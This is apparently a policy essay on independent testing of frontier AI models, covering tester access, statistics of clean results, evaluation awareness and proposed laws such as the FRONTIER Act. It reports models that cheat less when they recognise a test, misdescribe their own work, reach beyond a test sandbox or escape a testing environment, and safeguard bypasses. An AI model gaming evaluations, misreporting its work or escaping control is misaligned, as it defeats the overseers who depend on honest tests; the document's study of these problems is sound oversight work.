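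The developer can instead supply a version without safeguards, either by switching off the filters or by providing a "helpful-only" model, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. If this version breaks into a simulated hospital, the tester knows that the model has the skill and the public's protection depends on the safeguards. If it fails, the tester can't tell whether the model lacked the skill, misunderstood its tools or held back on purpose.

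Reading the model's written reasoning can help testers separate these explanations. They might find that the model had a sound plan but misread an error message, in which case better tools would probably raise its score. However, visible reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what models are doing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

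Researchers call all of this black-box access, because the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and often the right to train it further. If a little extra training lets the model break into the hospital, the tester knows that others who retrain it could easily give it the same skill. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. The tester may also see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, and can use these probabilities to estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without waiting for one to appear.

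White-box access lets a tester inspect and alter the whole model. For example, the tester can look for internal activity that accompanies deception, then suppress it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This can reveal a tendency that no prompt triggered, though researchers can't yet read a model's internals reliably enough to rule one out.

Tests on the model alone can't show whether the company monitors every copy it runs, or whether the answers to a test were in the training data. To find out, the tester needs access to the company's records and staff. Brundage and colleagues call access to training data, source code, logs and similar material "outside-the-box". Records of the company's own tests can also show whether a low score reflected a weak model or a weak test.

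Deeper access creates security risks. An outsider who sees enough word probabilities might work out parts of the model's design, and a leaked list of weaknesses would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and letting testers work through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises. They suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for large jumps in ability, and white-box access when a release decision depends on the result.

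Time also limits what testers can do. In an early plan, the AI Security Institute allowed one to two weeks for automated tests, including checking and reporting, and several weeks for full expert red-teaming or trials with human volunteers. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or repeat failed tests. But if testing takes longer, the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply to the version it releases.

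### What testers have received

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared how eight companies had used outside testers for a leading model. Much of its information came from the companies' answers to a survey. The length of access to Anthropic's model, also shown in the table, comes from Charnock and colleagues.

| Company and model | Longest continuous access before release | Deepest access to the model |
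|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | More than two weeks, up to three | Helpful-only or base version, without filters |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than three weeks, up to five | Black-box access with filters off |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | Helpful-only or base version, without filters |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About a week | Early version of the model |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Helpful-only or base version, without filters |
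| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | No outside testing mentioned | No outside testing mentioned |

The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic gave outside testers less time than that, and xAI gave them more. But xAI didn't name its testers, so the public can't ask them how they used the time. Google didn't name its testers either, and its own staff rated the severity of the testers' findings and wrote the reports. OpenAI named nine organisations, including CAISI and the British institute, but the outside tests finished only after it had deployed the model widely inside the company.

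None of the entries records white-box access, even though the Code lists a model's internal activity among its examples of what evaluators might need.

Access varied even more in 2026. METR's team embedded at Anthropic got far more access than any listed in the 2025 table. The British institute tested Mythos 5 without the model's usual cyber safeguards, but OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly withheld later models from the institute.

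### How much a clean result proves

If a model never misbehaves in 3,000 trials, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. This is because a model with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n trials in a row, and that chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. If people use the model ten million times a day, it could still fail up to 10,000 times a day.

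| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials can't show that. A limit of 0.1 per cent might be good enough for rude answers, but it would be useless for working instructions for a weapon.

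The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and they rarely are. A tester typically writes a few dozen scenarios and runs each many times. If the model behaves well in one run of a scenario, it will probably do so in the next, so the second run adds little information. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With 30 scenarios, 100 runs of each and a correlation of only 0.1, 3,000 trials provide about as much information as 275 independent ones. The highest plausible failure rate rises from 0.1 to about 1.1 per cent. A tester who has seen no failures can't estimate the correlation from the results.

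The trials should also resemble real use, which is harder for outsiders to arrange because developers hold the records of real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations from users who allow it, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. The company then counts how often the new model misbehaves to predict how it will behave after release. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, though the worst were off by roughly ten times that.

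OpenAI also tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. If the true rate were 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, an estimate off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 4 or 24. Outsiders are at a disadvantage, but they can still catch a large change in a common failure with public data.

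Neither data set would reveal very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages, a rate that could mean 50 failures a day at ten million messages a day. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of turning up in a million trials. A low average failure rate also offers little protection against attackers, because they search for a request that works and then repeat it.

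### Models that recognise tests

Even thirty million clean test results would reveal little about how a model behaves in public use if it behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested.

Models have become quite good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means roughly that, given one test and one real conversation, the model would pick out the test 89 per cent of the time.

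The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family scored highest. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 to 0.89, Google's from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. These figures measure what a model can do when someone asks it directly. They don't measure whether it checks for signs of a test unprompted, and its answers could also be dishonest.

A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, and if it does, it may behave better or worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results a great deal, and the correct purpose and a false one changed them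 in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps were those that most often guessed the purpose wrongly, so some tests may make a model look more dangerous than it is.

A later and more worrying result comes from peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, which put two Anthropic models in an artificial environment that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a test that a model recognises could miss most of its cheating.

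When Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release in February 2026, it found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo therefore thought it could learn little about the model's alignment "without substantial further experiments", according to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. Apollo was right to be cautious, but a developer in a hurry could easily report the same result as "no problems found".

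Anthropic could go further because it had access to the model's internals. According to a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, misbehaviour rose moderately when Anthropic suppressed an internal signal associated with recognising tests. Ivanov guesses that Apollo did not have this white-box access. With it, an outsider could have run the same experiment and reached at least a partial conclusion.

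Counting how often a model mentions tests is a poor way to measure how often it recognises them. Forkast reports that Apollo found such remarks in 16 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 per cent for an early version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised just as many and mentioned them less.

Realistic tests are a better remedy. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled as tests 5.4 per cent of real conversations, 5.1 per cent of replayed ones and almost all of the traditional tests. Outsiders could also replay private conversations if developers let them do so without taking the data away.

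### What outsiders have found

Despite these limits, outside testers regularly find problems. By December 2025, the British institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time its experts needed to find a general bypass had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, so developers' safeguards were improving, but a skilled team could still get past them.

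UK AISI has also caught models cheating in its tests. In one case, the institute had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The institute warns that its counts of cheating are minimums because its monitor may miss some cases.

Some findings need to be checked more than once. The automatic grader had marked a few of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, and peralice at first took these for grader errors. Closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed its work, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. A tester who relied on the model's account would have judged the model honest.

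METR's small teams found new weaknesses in the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI within three weeks. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, says that repeating a company's tests often reveals subtle but important issues, such as mistakes in how the company ran the tests or unnoticed biases in the scoring methods.

All this is strong evidence that developers' own testing misses flaws, but much weaker evidence that outsiders catch most of them, because nobody knows how many flaws both groups have overlooked.

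### Government and private testers

Private testers currently have the deepest known access. METR's team at Anthropic can talk to staff and use internal tools. UK AISI advertises "priority access to top models" but depends on the companies' goodwill. The European AI Office has a legal right to examine models and would have deeper access than either if it used that right.

The two kinds of tester differ less in skill than people tend to assume, because they recruit from the same places. The British institute's early staff included senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its worst mistake also resembled the companies' mistakes. After its agents acted against real people during a cyber test, the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, according to UK AISI's *Building a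 more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By October it could resume most of its testing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped it, and a small private tester could not count on such help.

Pay is a bigger obstacle for the American government than for the British one. CAISI must follow federal salary limits, and its annual allocation is about a seventh of the commitments METR raised in six months.

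Governments have a clear advantage in classified knowledge. The Forum says that outsiders may be especially helpful in classified or highly specialised areas, where a developer may lack the data or expertise. In the United States, this advantage belongs mainly to the NSA and the weapons laboratories, not to CAISI. It would be sensible to give the NSA and the laboratories the tests that require classified information, and to leave the study of how models behave inside companies to private teams, which already have the access.

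### Measuring the testers

Giving testers models with known flaws is the best way to find out how much they miss. A neutral body could prepare 20 copies of a model and plant a hidden flaw in ten of them. Testers would examine all 20 without knowing which ones were flawed. Without the sound copies, a tester could get a perfect score by declaring every model dangerous.

There are small-scale precedents. In December 2025 UK AISI published the results of an "auditing game" that compared ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. The planted flaws should include some of this kind, since ordinary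 tests are most likely to miss them.

The organisers could give some teams only black-box access and others the model's internals, company records or more time. Developers would have a hard time defending black-box access alone if the teams with deeper access found many more flaws, but would have a good reason to keep their internals private if those teams found no more. One round would not be enough, because a team that found eight of ten flaws might have a true success rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident.

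In a second experiment, the developer of a real model would give the same fixed version to several bodies, perhaps the British institute, METR and a commercial firm. None would see the others' results, or the developer's, before reporting. Disagreements would show how much a verdict depends on who did the testing.

The overlap between their findings would also give a rough estimate of how many flaws they had all missed, by a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so its 15 are probably about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five. The real number would probably be higher, because both teams are likely to find the obvious flaws and miss the same obscure ones.

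## Whether testing should be mandatory and able to stop a release

What happens after an outside tester finds a dangerous flaw depends on the law. People who call for "mandatory testing" can mean any of three different duties.

A duty to publish requires the developer to disclose how it tested a model and what it found. A duty to be tested requires the developer to let an outsider test the model. A duty to pass keeps the model off the market until someone accepts the results. A developer could fulfil the first two duties and still sell a model that had failed every test.

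Officials may also have the power to stop a model's release, which people often confuse with a duty to pass testing before release. If the regulator is slow or short of staff, a duty to pass keeps the model off the market until the regulator acts, whereas a power to stop lets the model go on sale unless the regulator objects in time.

| Law or proposal | Must the developer publish? | Must it let outsiders test? | Must the model pass before release? | Can officials stop it? |
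|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Full report to the AI Office, perhaps a public summary | Yes, if the AI Office asks; other outsiders under the Code, with exceptions | No | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | Yes | Yes, for larger developers | No | Yes, in an emergency |

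Amodei's aviation model comes close to a duty to pass, as does the second stage of Hassabis's plan.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make outside checks compulsory without requiring anyone to approve a release. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties. One of them, Erin Houchin, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

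The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. The draft ran to nearly 300 pages and also covered schools, jobs and research. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would have put CAISI in charge of licensing independent verification organisations (IVOs), with $100 million a year, and overridden state laws on model development for three years. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the override.

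The sponsors kept the part on frontier safety and narrowed the override. They cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and added an emergency power to stop a model, but dropped the draft's protection for whistleblowers and its funding for enforcement. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, rather than CAISI, would run the system. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who called the draft "net-negative as written" but the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

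The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and sorts their developers into three tiers.

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outsider to audit this every year |
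| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Also retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

A company has to meet both limits to enter a tier, so one that had spent $12 billion but earned only $40 million would need neither an audit nor an IVO. King would include companies that meet either limit. He also objects that the Under Secretary can raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if better methods let developers train dangerous models with less computing power.

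The yearly audit checks whether a company followed its framework, while an IVO can assess the framework itself. An IVO could have objected that OpenAI's framework allowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, even if an auditor had confirmed that the company followed it.

An IVO must report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to get a finding softened before the government sees it. The assessment also covers models that the company uses only internally. But the reports are not tied to releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and all three releases could have fallen between two reports. The bill limits this problem by requiring a supplementary report within seven days if the IVO concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary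 can also order an extra assessment at any time.

If the IVO recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill fines a developer that refuses access, ignores the deadline or misrepresents its response, but not one that answers on time and leaves the problem largely unfixed. Except in an emergency, the IVO's main way to put pressure on a developer is the public version of its report, which the developer may redact to protect interests such as trade secrets and security.

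### Who pays the verifier, and what counts as safe

The developer would choose its own IVO, and testers have the most reason to be lenient when the developer chooses them. But the bill bars the yearly auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. An IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding. The Commerce Department would write the detailed conflict-of-interest rules.

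King expects reputation to keep IVOs good because no developer wants a slow or incompetent one, but a developer may not want a strict one either. The better protection is the list of reasons for which an IVO must lose its licence, including a misleading plan, failure to follow the plan, loss of independence, outdated methods and neglect of its legal duties. It must also lose its licence if a model it verified proves inadequately protected, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated auditors' readings, but the bill doesn't require that any particular share be re-checked.

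Fear of lawsuits would do little to keep IVOs strict, because the bill protects them from claims over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A small non-profit might refuse the work without this protection, but it means that the risk of losing their licence is almost the only pressure on IVOs to be strict.

The IVO's verdict depends on whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $300 billion in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $5 trillion. The model is acceptable if the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, which makes the expected loss $50 billion, but not if the chance is 7 per cent, which makes it $350 billion. Nobody can yet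 tell these two probabilities apart, so an IVO could reach either verdict in good faith.

Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks too, but they have trial results for both. The definition also lets a more useful model carry more risk, even if the people who would suffer in a disaster get few of the benefits. A fixed limit on the chance of disaster would avoid the second problem, though that chance would be just as hard to measure.

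Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and every day would count separately, so a company that refused an IVO access for a year could owe $365 million. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said in June that without federal staff to pursue violations, the draft would be "just words on paper", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). His criticism applies more strongly to the final bill, which charges developers for the cost of registering them but authorises no money for the rest of the work.

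### Emergency orders and state law

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill uses the same thresholds for deaths and damage as SB 53. An IVO that sees such a risk must alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. Before issuing one, the Secretary normally has to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if there is no time. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must produce the evidence. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding. Anyone who breaks an order faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could also face up to ten years in prison.

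The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to the export-control letter that Anthropic received in June, but it would have helped the company only in part, because that letter cited the danger from foreign military intelligence services. A future Secretary could again cite espionage. A Secretary who used the new power instead could keep a model off the market for weeks before there was a final order, and until then courts could hear only constitutional claims. The developer would at least get a hearing, and Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days.

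The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all fall within these areas. States could argue from the word "new" that they may keep acts they have already passed, though the ban on enforcement suggests that the sponsors mean to replace them. The override has no end date, while the one in the draft would have lasted three years. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The bill partly addresses that complaint by leaving states free to regulate how people use AI and to protect children. The complaint still applies to catastrophic risk, because a state that found the federal audits too weak could not require better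 ones.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced and had taken no further step by early September. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. If the bill hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January, it lapses and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A new version would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

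### OpenAI's request to Congress

On 9 September, six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI asked Congress for binding rules. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by the company's chief global affairs officer, calls for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation", with common tests, independent assessment and clear rules for reporting incidents. The paper says the rules should apply to the few well-funded companies with the most capable systems, and that Congress should pass them before it adjourns. Lehane also endorsed four California bills, two of which deal with independent assessors and AI auditors.

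A week later Lehane backed parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time OpenAI has supported a federal requirement that a third party assess developers' work.

OpenAI accepted duties to publish and to have its models tested, but did not ask for a requirement that the models pass. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists compulsory alignment tests before deployment among the company's demands. But Lehane describes such a test only as OpenAI's own practice before it uses a model more widely inside the company. He does want governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but doesn't say who would enforce the agreement.

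Stanciuc is right that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI already pays outside assessors and publishes system cards, so these rules would cost it less than they would a rival that does neither. That is a good reason to read the details carefully but a weak reason to reject the rules, since one of their purposes is to force less careful companies to catch up.

### The British debate

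Britain has a well-regarded public tester, but no law requires developers to cooperate with it. On 18 November, MPs from three parties published the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in the country's rules. According to the report, the government has no statutory power to access models or halt their deployment, developers don't have to prove safety before release, and there are too few safeguards for irreversible releases, which would include open weights.

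The committee also points out that a right of access alone would not be enough, because nothing has to happen if the AI Security Institute tests a model and disagrees with the company about whether it is safe. The MPs think the government should decide which risks society accepts, and answer to Parliament for that decision.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked for immediate action in September, mostly because of other harms. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) discusses deepfake sexual images, the profiling of prisoners and face recognition in public places. Testing whether a frontier model can attack a power grid would do little about these harms.

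Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing in a BBC interview on 6 December. He thought British rules would have limited effect because most frontier AI comes from the United States and China (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He mainly feared that Britain might lose access to the best models, which he said would be "counterproductive" (Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026). He also said that Britain relies on regulators for each sector (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026).

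The fear of losing access is reasonable, because a developer facing an expensive test in one medium-sized market might launch there late or not at all. The leading American developers still do business in the EU despite its stricter rules, which is some reassurance, but the EU is a much bigger market, so they have more reason to accept its rules. Reynolds's argument therefore works well against a requirement to pass a test that only Britain imposes, but less well against a requirement to give the institute roughly what the European AI Office can already demand.

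Britain's hands-off approach to developers has not secured everything it wants either. An American order in June cut off British users, along with everyone else, from Anthropic's models, and the institute has reportedly been refused early access to later ones. Sector regulators can't fill that gap. A health regulator can check an AI product that hospitals buy, but no sector regulator is obviously suited to handle a model that escapes during its developer's own tests.

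### The case for compulsion, tested on 2026

A developer can withdraw voluntary access whenever a test becomes inconvenient. The reported refusals in Britain are the clearest example. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, an earlier committee had already found in 2024 that the institute could not get some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the November 2023 AI summit. The committee asked the next government to name the companies that refused.

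However, companies have sometimes voluntarily given assessors more access than any law has secured, as Anthropic did with METR's embedded team. A legal duty could guarantee a minimum level of access, but it would not make employees speak frankly to an assessor. It could even lead the companies that now offer the most access to offer less, if they came to treat the legal minimum as all they needed to provide.

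The other main argument is that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage. This is a likely reason four leading developers have weakened or dropped their promises to pause, though they could also have changed their minds about the danger. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against this argument, but the company had a replacement ready within weeks. A company with less money or no replacement would find that decision much harder.

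A testing requirement for all companies would change most at those such as Meta, which mentioned no outside testing in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison. Since then, Meta has only promised to hire an auditor, and that promise is unenforceable.

### The case against compulsion, tested on 2026

The objection that testing delays releases applies to a duty to pass but hardly to the other two duties. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer publish its report on the day of release, without waiting for anyone. A duty to pass could cause long delays if testers were scarce. Suppose six developers each release five major models a year, and one team takes four weeks to test each model. Three teams could handle those 120 weeks of work if releases were evenly spaced, but they would fall behind whenever several models arrived together, as happened in June and July 2026. Delay also harms safety,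 because defenders use new models to find and fix flaws. Giving defenders early access, as the government and OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, removes part of that harm. The public got that model 13 days later than planned.

The more realistic danger of capture is that verifiers become lenient. A compulsory scheme guarantees them an income from a handful of clients, so being the easiest verifier to work with is more profitable than in a voluntary market. Large companies are unlikely to be able to use the FRONTIER Act's rules to keep out small ones, because audits begin only at $1 billion of spending.

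A compulsory test may also make people trust a model too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches six of those ten and fails 5 per cent of the safe ones. Requiring models to pass would keep out six dangerous models and four or five safe ones, but give four dangerous models official approval. That is a good result if everyone stays careful. But if approval led users and companies to drop other precautions, and each approved dangerous model then did more than two and a half times as much harm, the requirement would increase total harm.

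The worry that tests could give false assurance is more than theoretical, because METR doubts whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Regulators can reduce false assurance by acting against models that fail a test without certifying those that pass.

Any national rule would only partly cover foreign and open-weight models. The FRONTIER Act could apply to a Chinese developer that does business in the United States, but collecting a fine in Beijing would be difficult. If the lag of four to six months that CAISI found for GLM-5.2 is typical, blocking a dangerous American model would still give defenders a few months to prepare before criminals can download a similar one. The argument for an indefinite block is weaker, unless the danger is that the model itself will escape its developer's control.

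Of the objections to mandatory testing, the one best supported by events in 2026 is that it would give officials political control over releases, given how they treated Anthropic and OpenAI in June. But no testing law existed then. A law that defined the grounds for stopping a release, required findings to be published and allowed appeals would give officials less discretion. It would do little about informal pressure, because a company that complies with a request has no order to challenge in court.

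### Starting voluntary and hardening later

Many people favor starting with voluntary testing and making it compulsory once it works. This lets testers make mistakes before their verdicts carry legal force, and Hassabis and Bengio both accept it in some form. But testing may never become compulsory. Britain has relied on voluntary access since 2023, and MPs complained in 2026 about the same gap they had found in 2024. The American companies planning the Standards Authority have set no date for making testing compulsory.

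The FRONTIER Act phases in its duties by law, which is safer, but one of its starting dates could be delayed indefinitely. Very large developers must have an IVO one year after the government first licenses an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement". If the Commerce Department took the full 180 days to write its rules and licensed an IVO immediately afterwards, the duty would begin about 18 months after the bill became law. If no qualified organisation applied, the duty would never begin.

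A better design would specify in advance what evidence a country needs before moving from one stage to the next. Each duty needs different evidence, because a wrong decision has worse consequences as the duties get stricter.

| Change | Evidence that should trigger it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing becomes compulsory | A leading developer refuses a qualified tester, or outsiders find serious problems that its own report missed | Both have happened, though the refusals rest on press reports |
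| Officials may stop a model that fails a specific test | Different testers can repeat the failure with the public safeguards switched on | Feasible for some hacking tests, much harder for deception |
| Every frontier model must pass before release | Testers find most deliberately planted flaws, separate teams usually agree, and they can finish within a fixed time | Nobody has measured this for frontier testers |

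Legislators could also set a date when testing becomes compulsory unless they vote to postpone it. Companies would then have a reason to help build good tests while testing is still voluntary, because their models would soon have to take them.

Open weights may justify an earlier requirement to pass safety tests, limited to the most dangerous skills, because nobody can recall the weights if clear evidence of danger emerges after release.
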